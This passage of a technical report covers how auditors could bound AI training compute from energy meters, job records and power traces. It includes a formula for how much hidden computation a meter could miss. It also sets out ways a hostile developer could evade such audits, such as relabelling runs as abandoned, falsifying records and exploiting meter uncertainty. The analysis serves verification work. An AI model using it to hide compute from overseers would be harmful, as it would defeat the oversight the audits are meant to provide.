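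Neither percentage comes from a long run at that scale, and the 44% depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. That rate, one failure every 18 minutes, is about 6.4 a day per 1,000 servers, close to the 6.5 that Kokolis and colleagues measured on the larger of the two research clusters. At the rate of 2.3 from the 32,000-GPU job, a failure would occur about every 50 minutes, and the run would spend about 80% of its time training even with the old 10-minute recovery.

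Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 separate lost time from lost work more clearly. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the chips were computing for 93.4% of the run, and about 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks while engineers debugged the model. If the final model kept none of those steps, the time divides as follows:

| Use of time | Share |
|---|---|
| Steps that the final model kept | 89.2% |
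| Steps computed but not kept | 4.2% |
| No training computation | 6.6% |

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports the same run's "goodput," or rate of effective training progress, as 93%. This appears to be the earlier report's 93.4%, a figure that includes replayed and rolled-back steps. An auditor given a goodput figure should ask whether it counts discarded steps as progress.

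### Preliminary and abandoned runs

Developers train many models that they never release. Some are small tests that help them choose the design of the final run, and others are serious attempts that fail. *BootSeer* (2025) lists several reasons for ending a job early, including a sudden rise in the model's errors, a new method that brings no quick improvement and a more important job that needs the machines.

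Together, this work costs much more than the final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Total R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
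| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they went public in Hong Kong, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, the chips' likely utilization and rental prices. MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model with few published details. The OpenAI figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

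If energy use followed spending, a developer would use between 62 and 170 GWh on other research and development for every 18 GWh of final training. The 8 GWh of research jobs at the site in the worked example would then be a small part of the developer's total, and the rest would have been used at other sites or at other times.

The ratio of operations could be quite different from the ratio of spending. Denain and Wu note that research jobs tend to use their GPUs less efficiently because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between runs. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a short 128-GPU job that took 151.5 minutes to train a recommendation model, of which only 90 went to effective training. Preparing the program's code for the GPUs took another 30 minutes, and starting the training software took 15. These delays are fixed, so they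 take up a much smaller share of a run that lasts for weeks.

The size of the final run is also a poor measure of the total effort. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included.

### What the European guidelines count

Whether preliminary work matters legally depends on what the law means by training compute. For models that might pose systemic risk, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count compute cumulatively, across pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines also give examples of what to include and what to leave out:

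| Include | May leave out |
|---|---|
| Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work |
| Generating training data that isn't publicly accessible, even the samples the developer discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or starts it from | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one |
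| | Exploratory research that helped only through what people learned |
| | Failed experiments in generating data, if the developer discards the results |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Recomputing intermediate results to save memory |

The last exclusion covers recomputation within the run. To save memory, a chip can discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If it recomputes all of them, it performs about a third more operations than the six per parameter per token that the standard formula assumes. These extra operations use energy, but the developer need not report them.

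The guidelines don't mention training steps lost to a crash. One could argue for including them because they updated the model's parameters, or for leaving them out because the run then discarded those updates, so they added nothing to the finished model's capabilities.

The guidelines also leave open whether to count lost steps, because developers may choose either of two calculation methods. The hardware method, based on chip-hours, includes lost steps, while the method based on parameters and tokens normally leaves them out.

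For most runs, counting lost steps changes the total by well under the 30% error that the guidelines allow, but it could matter near the threshold. A run that performed 1.05 × 10^25 operations and lost a tenth of them would have kept 0.945 × 10^25. It would exceed the European threshold only if lost steps count. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

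The hardware method can also count idle time as training. Meta reports utilization of 38% to 43% for various configurations of Llama 3. If a developer measured such a figure during normal steps but multiplied it by the full 1,296 hours in the example above, the result would include 55.9 hours of hanging and restarting as if the chips had been training, and would overstate the operations performed by 4.5%.

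### How each mistake changes the estimate

Suppose the research jobs at the worked site consisted of three activities:

- 2 GWh went to generating private training data for the declared model.
- 1 GWh went to an earlier run whose parameters the declared run started from.
- 5 GWh went to exploratory research.

The guidelines count the first two, so the cumulative total covers 21 GWh instead of 18. With the same conversion factor, the upper bound rises from 3.05 to 3.56 × 10^25 FLOP. Data generation is technically inference, and a power-trace classifier might label it that way, but the guidelines still count it as training compute.

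The table shows how common mistakes would affect the total, using the top of the usual range of FLOP per kWh:

| Mistake | Direction of the error | Largest error (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the 2 GWh of unallocated idle energy as computation | Too high | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Treating 1.1 GWh of execution-idle energy as normal training steps | Too high | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Leaving out the 1.8 GWh of lost work when estimating operations performed | Too low | 3.1 × 10^24 |
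| Leaving out the 3 GWh of earlier training and data generation | Too low | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Including the 5 GWh of exploratory research | Too high | 8.5 × 10^24 |

Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out and go unnoticed. An auditor who counted the idle GPUs but left out the lost work would assign 18.2 GWh to the run, which is very close to the right total.

Leaving out abandoned runs is the easiest of these mistakes for a developer to exploit. A developer could stop a run halfway, label it as abandoned and start a "new" run from its last checkpoint. The job log would show a short final run, even though the model was trained in both runs. To rule this out, the auditor needs the first checkpoint of the declared run and evidence of where its parameters came from. Until the developer provides both, the upper bound has to include the energy of any supposedly abandoned run that could have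 produced that checkpoint.

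## Turning attributed energy into a compute bound

The auditor has several figures for the declared run's energy, from 100 GWh on the utility meter to 18 GWh in the job records. Applying the usual conversion factor to each gives a compute bound, which is the lowest or highest number of operations consistent with the attributed energy and the stated assumptions.

### Bounds for an honest operator

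The table assumes that the operator's records are true and that the run used 16-bit numbers on H100s at 30% to 50% utilization.

| Evidence | Energy that could be the run's (GWh) | Lower bound (FLOP) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | 0–100 | 0 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Utility meter and PUE | 0–80 | 0 | 1.36 × 10^26 |
| Submeter on the developer's suite | 0–40 | 0 | 6.8 × 10^25 |
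| Power trace, split with a 10% error | 16.2–19.8 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Trusted job records | 18 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.05 × 10^25 |
| Job records, minus failed and repeated work | 16.2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.75 × 10^25 |

The suite's submeter readings are the first evidence to rule out that the run reached 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. The split power trace is the first to show that the run passed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

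The submeter's result depends on the number format and the chip. If the run used 8-bit numbers, the upper bound could double to 1.36 × 10^26, and the auditor would need the split trace or the job records to rule out 10^26. Newer chips have a similar effect, since Ardestani and colleagues report that a GB200 delivers twice the performance per watt of an H100.

The result for the European threshold is more robust. With 16.2 GWh, the run would have stayed below 10^25 only if its utilization was under about 18%, and Erben and colleagues consider 20% the low end of the typical range.

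The 10% error in the trace row is more optimistic than the earlier estimate from hourly readings, which gave 15.2 to 20.8 GWh. An auditor might get the error down to 10% by comparing the drops in power during several crashes. As with the hourly estimate, the row's upper bound holds only if the suite's remaining energy went to other work.

Subtracting failed work lowers both bounds by a tenth but doesn't make the estimate more precise. Once the auditor has job records, the upper bound is 1.67 times the lower one, entirely because the run's utilization is unknown. If the auditor could establish that utilization was between 38% and 42%, the 18 GWh would correspond to 2.3–2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a narrower range than any improvement to the meters could give.

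An auditor who accepts the developer's utilization figure is no longer making an independent check. Developers usually calculate utilization from the model's parameters and the tokens it processed per second, and they use the same numbers to calculate their reported compute. The auditor could get a better figure by running the developer's code on similar machines.

### Evidence that the computation ran

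Every lower bound above zero assumes that the run's energy went into training. A meter can't confirm this, because a GPU also draws power when it runs filler work to smooth the site's load or repeats calculations that nobody uses. Examining the electrical signal more closely may not help, since the current-based detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* responded the same way to normal training and to a run that discarded every model update.

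A developer near a legal threshold has little reason to fake extra training, because that would make its model look larger. Faking is a greater risk when the auditor wants to know whether the declared work explains all the energy the site used. Suppose the developer declares an 18 GWh run, but the real run used only 12 GWh and a secret one used the other 6 GWh. The declared energy would match the meter reading, yet the secret run could have performed 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

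*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor rerun parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the auditor can count the operations from the model and code, or measure them during the rerun. This method still needs research, because a dishonest developer could prepare code and data that pass a partial rerun without representing the full job.

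Future hardware could provide this evidence directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would issue a "receipt" with every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting values and add up the operations, as long as the system did not count any twice.

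#### Model operations and hardware operations

The auditor also has to know whether a figure includes operations repeated to save memory. This recomputation counts toward hardware operations but not model operations, and the European guidelines let developers leave it out.

The 30% to 50% range refers to model operations. If a developer calculated its 30% from hardware operations instead, up to a quarter of the 1.8 × 10^25 lower bound could be recomputation. The remaining 1.4 × 10^25 would still exceed the European threshold.

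#### Checking whether the declared work explains the chip-hours

Once the auditor has verified the declared operations, Baker and colleagues suggest calculating how many chip-hours they should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

The assumed utilization has to be high. Otherwise, a developer whose chips were more efficient than expected could finish the declared work early and use the spare time for something else.

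This caution creates a problem for honest developers. Suppose the declared run achieved 40% utilization and the auditor assumes that 50% was possible. The declared work then accounts for only 80% of the run's 17.1 million chip-hours. The chips could have performed 6 × 10^24 FLOP in the other 3.4 million, so the auditor can't treat those chip-hours as harmless without more evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with payment, or base the assumption on what similar runs have achieved in practice.

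### What changes with a hostile operator

A hostile operator may falsify records and choose settings that make the meter readings misleading. Most of the assumptions behind the first table then fail:

| Assumption | With an honest operator | With a hostile operator |
|---|---|---|
| Job records | 18 GWh went to the run | Any of the suite's 40 GWh might have |
| Declared work | All of it took place | Some may be invented to explain energy used elsewhere |
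| Utilization | 30% to 50% | As high as the chips can achieve |
| Number format | The one the developer reported | Hidden work may use a faster one |
| Energy per operation | Close to the measured average | Depends on settings the operator controls |

Baker and colleagues say that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. At 90%, the suite's 40 GWh would allow 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The auditor can therefore use the submeter reading to rule out 10^26 FLOP only with evidence about how the chips were used.

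The energy needed for each operation also varies. The conversion factor implies 2.1 to 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for an H100 and its share of the node, but a chip can use much more or less depending on its clock speed, the number format and the numbers it multiplies. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100, the NVIDIA chip before the H100, performed the same matrix multiplication with random numbers and with fixed ones. With random numbers, it drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower, so it used about 74% more energy for the same number of operations.

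Honest operators change some of these settings too. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that limiting each GB200 to 80% of its maximum power would get the most training out of their site's electricity supply. An auditor who assumed full power would use the wrong conversion factor for that site.

### A formula for hidden compute

The team that developed the cadence detector has also calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* considers one GPU whose operator declares some work and may secretly do more. The auditor has a perfect meter and knows that the declared work really ran. The formula uses these quantities:

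| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| C_max | The most operations the GPU could perform in the period at its published peak speed, in the declared number format | 312 trillion per second |
| h | Declared operations divided by C_max | Between 0 and 1 |
| r_hi, r_lo | The highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
| r_cov | The lowest energy that one hidden operation adds | 0.51 pJ |
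| ΔE₀ | The difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead energy | 41.2 W × the length of the period |
| g | The peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared format | 2 |

Overhead is the energy the GPU uses apart from its calculations, such as electrical leakage. The metered total has three parts:

total energy = energy of declared work + energy of hidden work + overhead

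The auditor becomes suspicious only if the total is more than honest work could have used. Honest work could have cost as much as r_hi per operation, with the overhead at its highest:

highest innocent total = r_hi × h × C_max + highest overhead

In the worst case, the declared work really cost only r_lo per operation and the overhead was at its lowest. The hidden work can then use the difference without raising the total above the innocent maximum:

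energy available for hidden work = (r_hi − r_lo) × h × C_max + ΔE₀

Dividing this by r_cov gives the largest possible number of hidden operations. Dividing again by C_max expresses it as a share of the GPU's capacity:

energy limit = h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov × C_max)

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. A faster number format allows g times as many operations in that time, so the time limit is (1 − h)g. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits:

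**hidden work ÷ C_max ≤ min[h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov × C_max), (1 − h)g]**

#### The result for an A100

With the measured values, the energy limit is 2.14h + 0.26 and the time limit is 2(1 − h). More declared work gives hidden work more cover but less time:

| Declared share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
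| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | **1.16** |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The worst case is 1.16, where the two limits meet. In one second, the GPU performs 131 trillion declared operations. The auditor's uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per operation leaves 143 joules unexplained, and the overhead leaves another 41. Those 184 joules could power 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 pJ each, or 1.16 times the 312 trillion that the GPU could perform in the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

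Ordinary language-model training is close to this worst case. At 40% utilization, the formula allows 2.8 hidden operations for every declared one, so the true total could be almost four times the reported total. That is well within the tenfold mismatch that Erben and colleagues would tolerate.

#### How the researchers measured the values

To find the energy per declared operation, the researchers ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 ways, combining five number formats, two arrangements of data in memory and six patterns of numbers. The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the pattern of numbers by a factor of 1.88 and the memory arrangement by only 4%. The formula's range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ covers only the 16-bit tests, because the researchers assume the auditor has checked the declared format.

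Measured overhead ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 W across five idle states, including a cold GPU with no program loaded and one that had just finished heavy work. Allowing for a 5% meter error in each direction widened the gap between the lowest and highest values to 41.2 W.

As the hidden work, they added increasing amounts of 8-bit calculation while keeping the declared work and the length of the test fixed. Each added operation used about 0.53 pJ, with a lower statistical bound of 0.51 pJ. Dividing the GPU's total energy by its total operations would have given a higher figure, because it would have attributed power the GPU was drawing anyway to the hidden work.

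The 1.16 is deliberately pessimistic. The researchers assume that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead can all use their minimum energy at the same time, which they don't show to be possible. They also use published peak speeds. In their own tests, 8-bit work ran only 1.25 times as fast as 16-bit work, and using those measured speeds would lower the result to 0.91.

In a constructed case on a real A100, hidden work reached 0.41 of the GPU's capacity while the total energy still passed the auditor's test. For the same amount of declared work, the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for this GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is too large for an auditor to ignore.

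### Conditions that lower the bound

The bound falls if the auditor has more information or can rule out some kinds of hidden work. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| Added condition | What changes in the formula | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has checked the declared number format | – | 1.16 |
| The auditor reruns the declared work and measures its energy | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
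| Hidden work costs at least as much as the cheaper of two measured AI workloads | r_cov rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The GPU had a program and its data loaded throughout | The overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work makes the largest difference in absolute terms, but the auditor must know the clock speed the operator used, and the researchers see no method ready for use that would confirm it reliably. The energy per operation changes with the chip's voltage, which rises and falls with its clock speed, so a rerun at a different speed doesn't show how much energy the original run used. The researchers estimate that this alone could change the energy by a factor of about 1.5, which would leave the bound near 1.

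The 0.05 pJ figure also assumes that the auditor's hardware closely matches the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s of the same model agreed to within 2% to 3%, which supports a figure of this size for identical chips. If the difference between two types of hardware were 0.2 pJ, the bound after rerunning would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The third condition excludes the kind of hidden work that uses the least energy. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. A more realistic figure comes from tests of one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, converted mostly to 8-bit numbers and run on real text. The two versions tested used at least 2.53 and 3.16 pJ per operation. Other useful calculations might use less energy, so an auditor would have to justify using the 2.53 pJ figure.

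For secret training runs, it may be more natural to assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, because the researchers consider 8-bit training from scratch unsuitable for building a frontier model. Under this assumption, r_cov rises to 0.76 pJ and g falls to 1, which reduces the worst case from 1.16 to 0.66 without rerunning. With rerunning at a known clock speed, it falls to 0.23.

### Adding the uncertainty of a shared meter

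The paper doesn't cover meters that several users share. The extension below is separate arithmetic based on the paper's formula, and nobody has tested it on a real site.

A shared meter adds one more term to the total, the energy of everyone else's equipment. If the auditor knows this energy only to within a range, the width of the range has the same effect as uncertainty about overhead. Hidden work can use the energy that the auditor has to allow for the other loads but that they didn't use. The formula therefore stays the same, with ΔE₀ replaced by:

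ΔE₀ + (highest possible energy of other loads − lowest possible energy of other loads)

If the other loads are uncertain by 50 W per audited GPU, the power range widens from 41.2 W to 91.2 W, and the last part of the energy limit rises from 0.26 to 0.57. The two limits then meet at h = 0.34, and the worst case rises from 1.16 to 1.31.

The table applies this to the example site by spreading different amounts of uncertain energy over the suite's 20,000 GPUs and the 90 days. It uses A100 values because comparable H100 measurements are not available, so the results show only the rough size of the effect.

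| Uncertain energy | Power per GPU (W) | Worst case with only the format checked | Worst case with all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.16 | 0.059 |
| 0.8 GWh that the job records don't explain | 19 | 1.21 | 0.082 |
| 1.2 GWh of error from subtracting the other tenants' energy | 28 | 1.24 | 0.094 |
| 2.2 GWh, or a steady load of 1 MW | 50 | 1.31 | 0.12 |
| 40 GWh, if nobody has metered the other tenants | 926 | 2.00 | 1.22 |

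Sharing a meter makes little difference to an auditor who knows only the number format, because the bound is already weak. For an auditor who has met all four conditions, an extra 50 W per GPU doubles the bound. Accurate submeters therefore matter most when the rest of the inspection is thorough.

In the last row, the worst case of 2.00 is the time limit for an otherwise idle GPU, so meter readings can no longer be used to rule out any hidden work the chips could physically perform. The bound reaches this limit once the other loads are uncertain by about 277 W per GPU.

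A small share of capacity can still be a large amount of compute. At their published peak speed, 20,000 H100s could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Hidden work using 5.9% of that would total 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. At 12%, it would total 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a secret run about the size of the declared one.

The extension is more cautious than necessary if the uncertainty comes from other tenants' electricity use. A developer that rents a suite can't make those tenants use less, so it would have to be lucky or well informed to take advantage of their quiet periods. But it does control its own inference and research jobs, so the auditor should assume the worst case for those.

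### What one GPU can't show about a data center

All the measurements behind the 1.16 come from one model of A100, on one cluster with one software version. The researchers couldn't set the clock speed, so they estimated its effect from published figures. A hostile operator may be able to change the clock speed, which could widen the range of energy per operation beyond 1.10 to 2.19 pJ and raise the bound above 1.16.

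The energy readings also came from the GPU's built-in counter. In a hostile setting, an auditor would need an external meter, which would also record conversion losses and cooling. The added uncertainty about this overhead would raise the bound again.

The bound is harder to calculate for thousands of GPUs than for one, because the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them and which number formats they use, and each GPU has its own limit on spare time. The researchers leave a formula for a whole facility as an open question. The shared-meter table above avoids the problem by treating all 20,000 GPUs as identical and using one average value of h.

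Measuring each chip separately would avoid the errors from subtracting other equipment's energy. But Baker and colleagues warn that it could require redesigning servers to fit a sensor beside each of thousands of GPUs.

### Combining power with other checks

The researchers conclude that power readings alone constrain hidden compute only weakly and that auditors should combine them with other evidence. Their clearest example of such evidence is clock speed. A circuit emits radio waves at its switching frequency, so an antenna beside the rack might reveal the GPU's clock speed. The auditor could then look up the voltage and rerun the declared work under the same conditions. Nobody has yet shown that this works for an audit.

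Overhead accounts for about 70% of the 0.059 that remains after all four conditions. Measuring the GPU's overhead directly with a trusted instrument would also lower the bound, to 0.030.

The formula uses only total energy, so the pattern of power over time is additional evidence that training took place. Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective way of hiding this pattern would require 93% to 267% more compute to train a small model equally well. An operator who hid the pattern would therefore have even more energy to explain.

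Comparing the power signal with recordings of the declared work could catch other hidden jobs, but the auditor has to supervise the recordings. In the tests on GPU supply current, adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely. False alarms didn't increase, so an auditor would have had no sign of the problem.

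Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that identifying a chip's work from power readings would be difficult if a government were trying to deceive the inspectors. They consider it more feasible if the inspectors get temporary access to the code. They also propose limiting the network connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but an external connection too slow for the data that large training runs exchange, though still sufficient for answering users' text requests. This would make it harder to combine thousands of GPUs with unexplained energy use into one large run, regardless of what the meter missed on each GPU.
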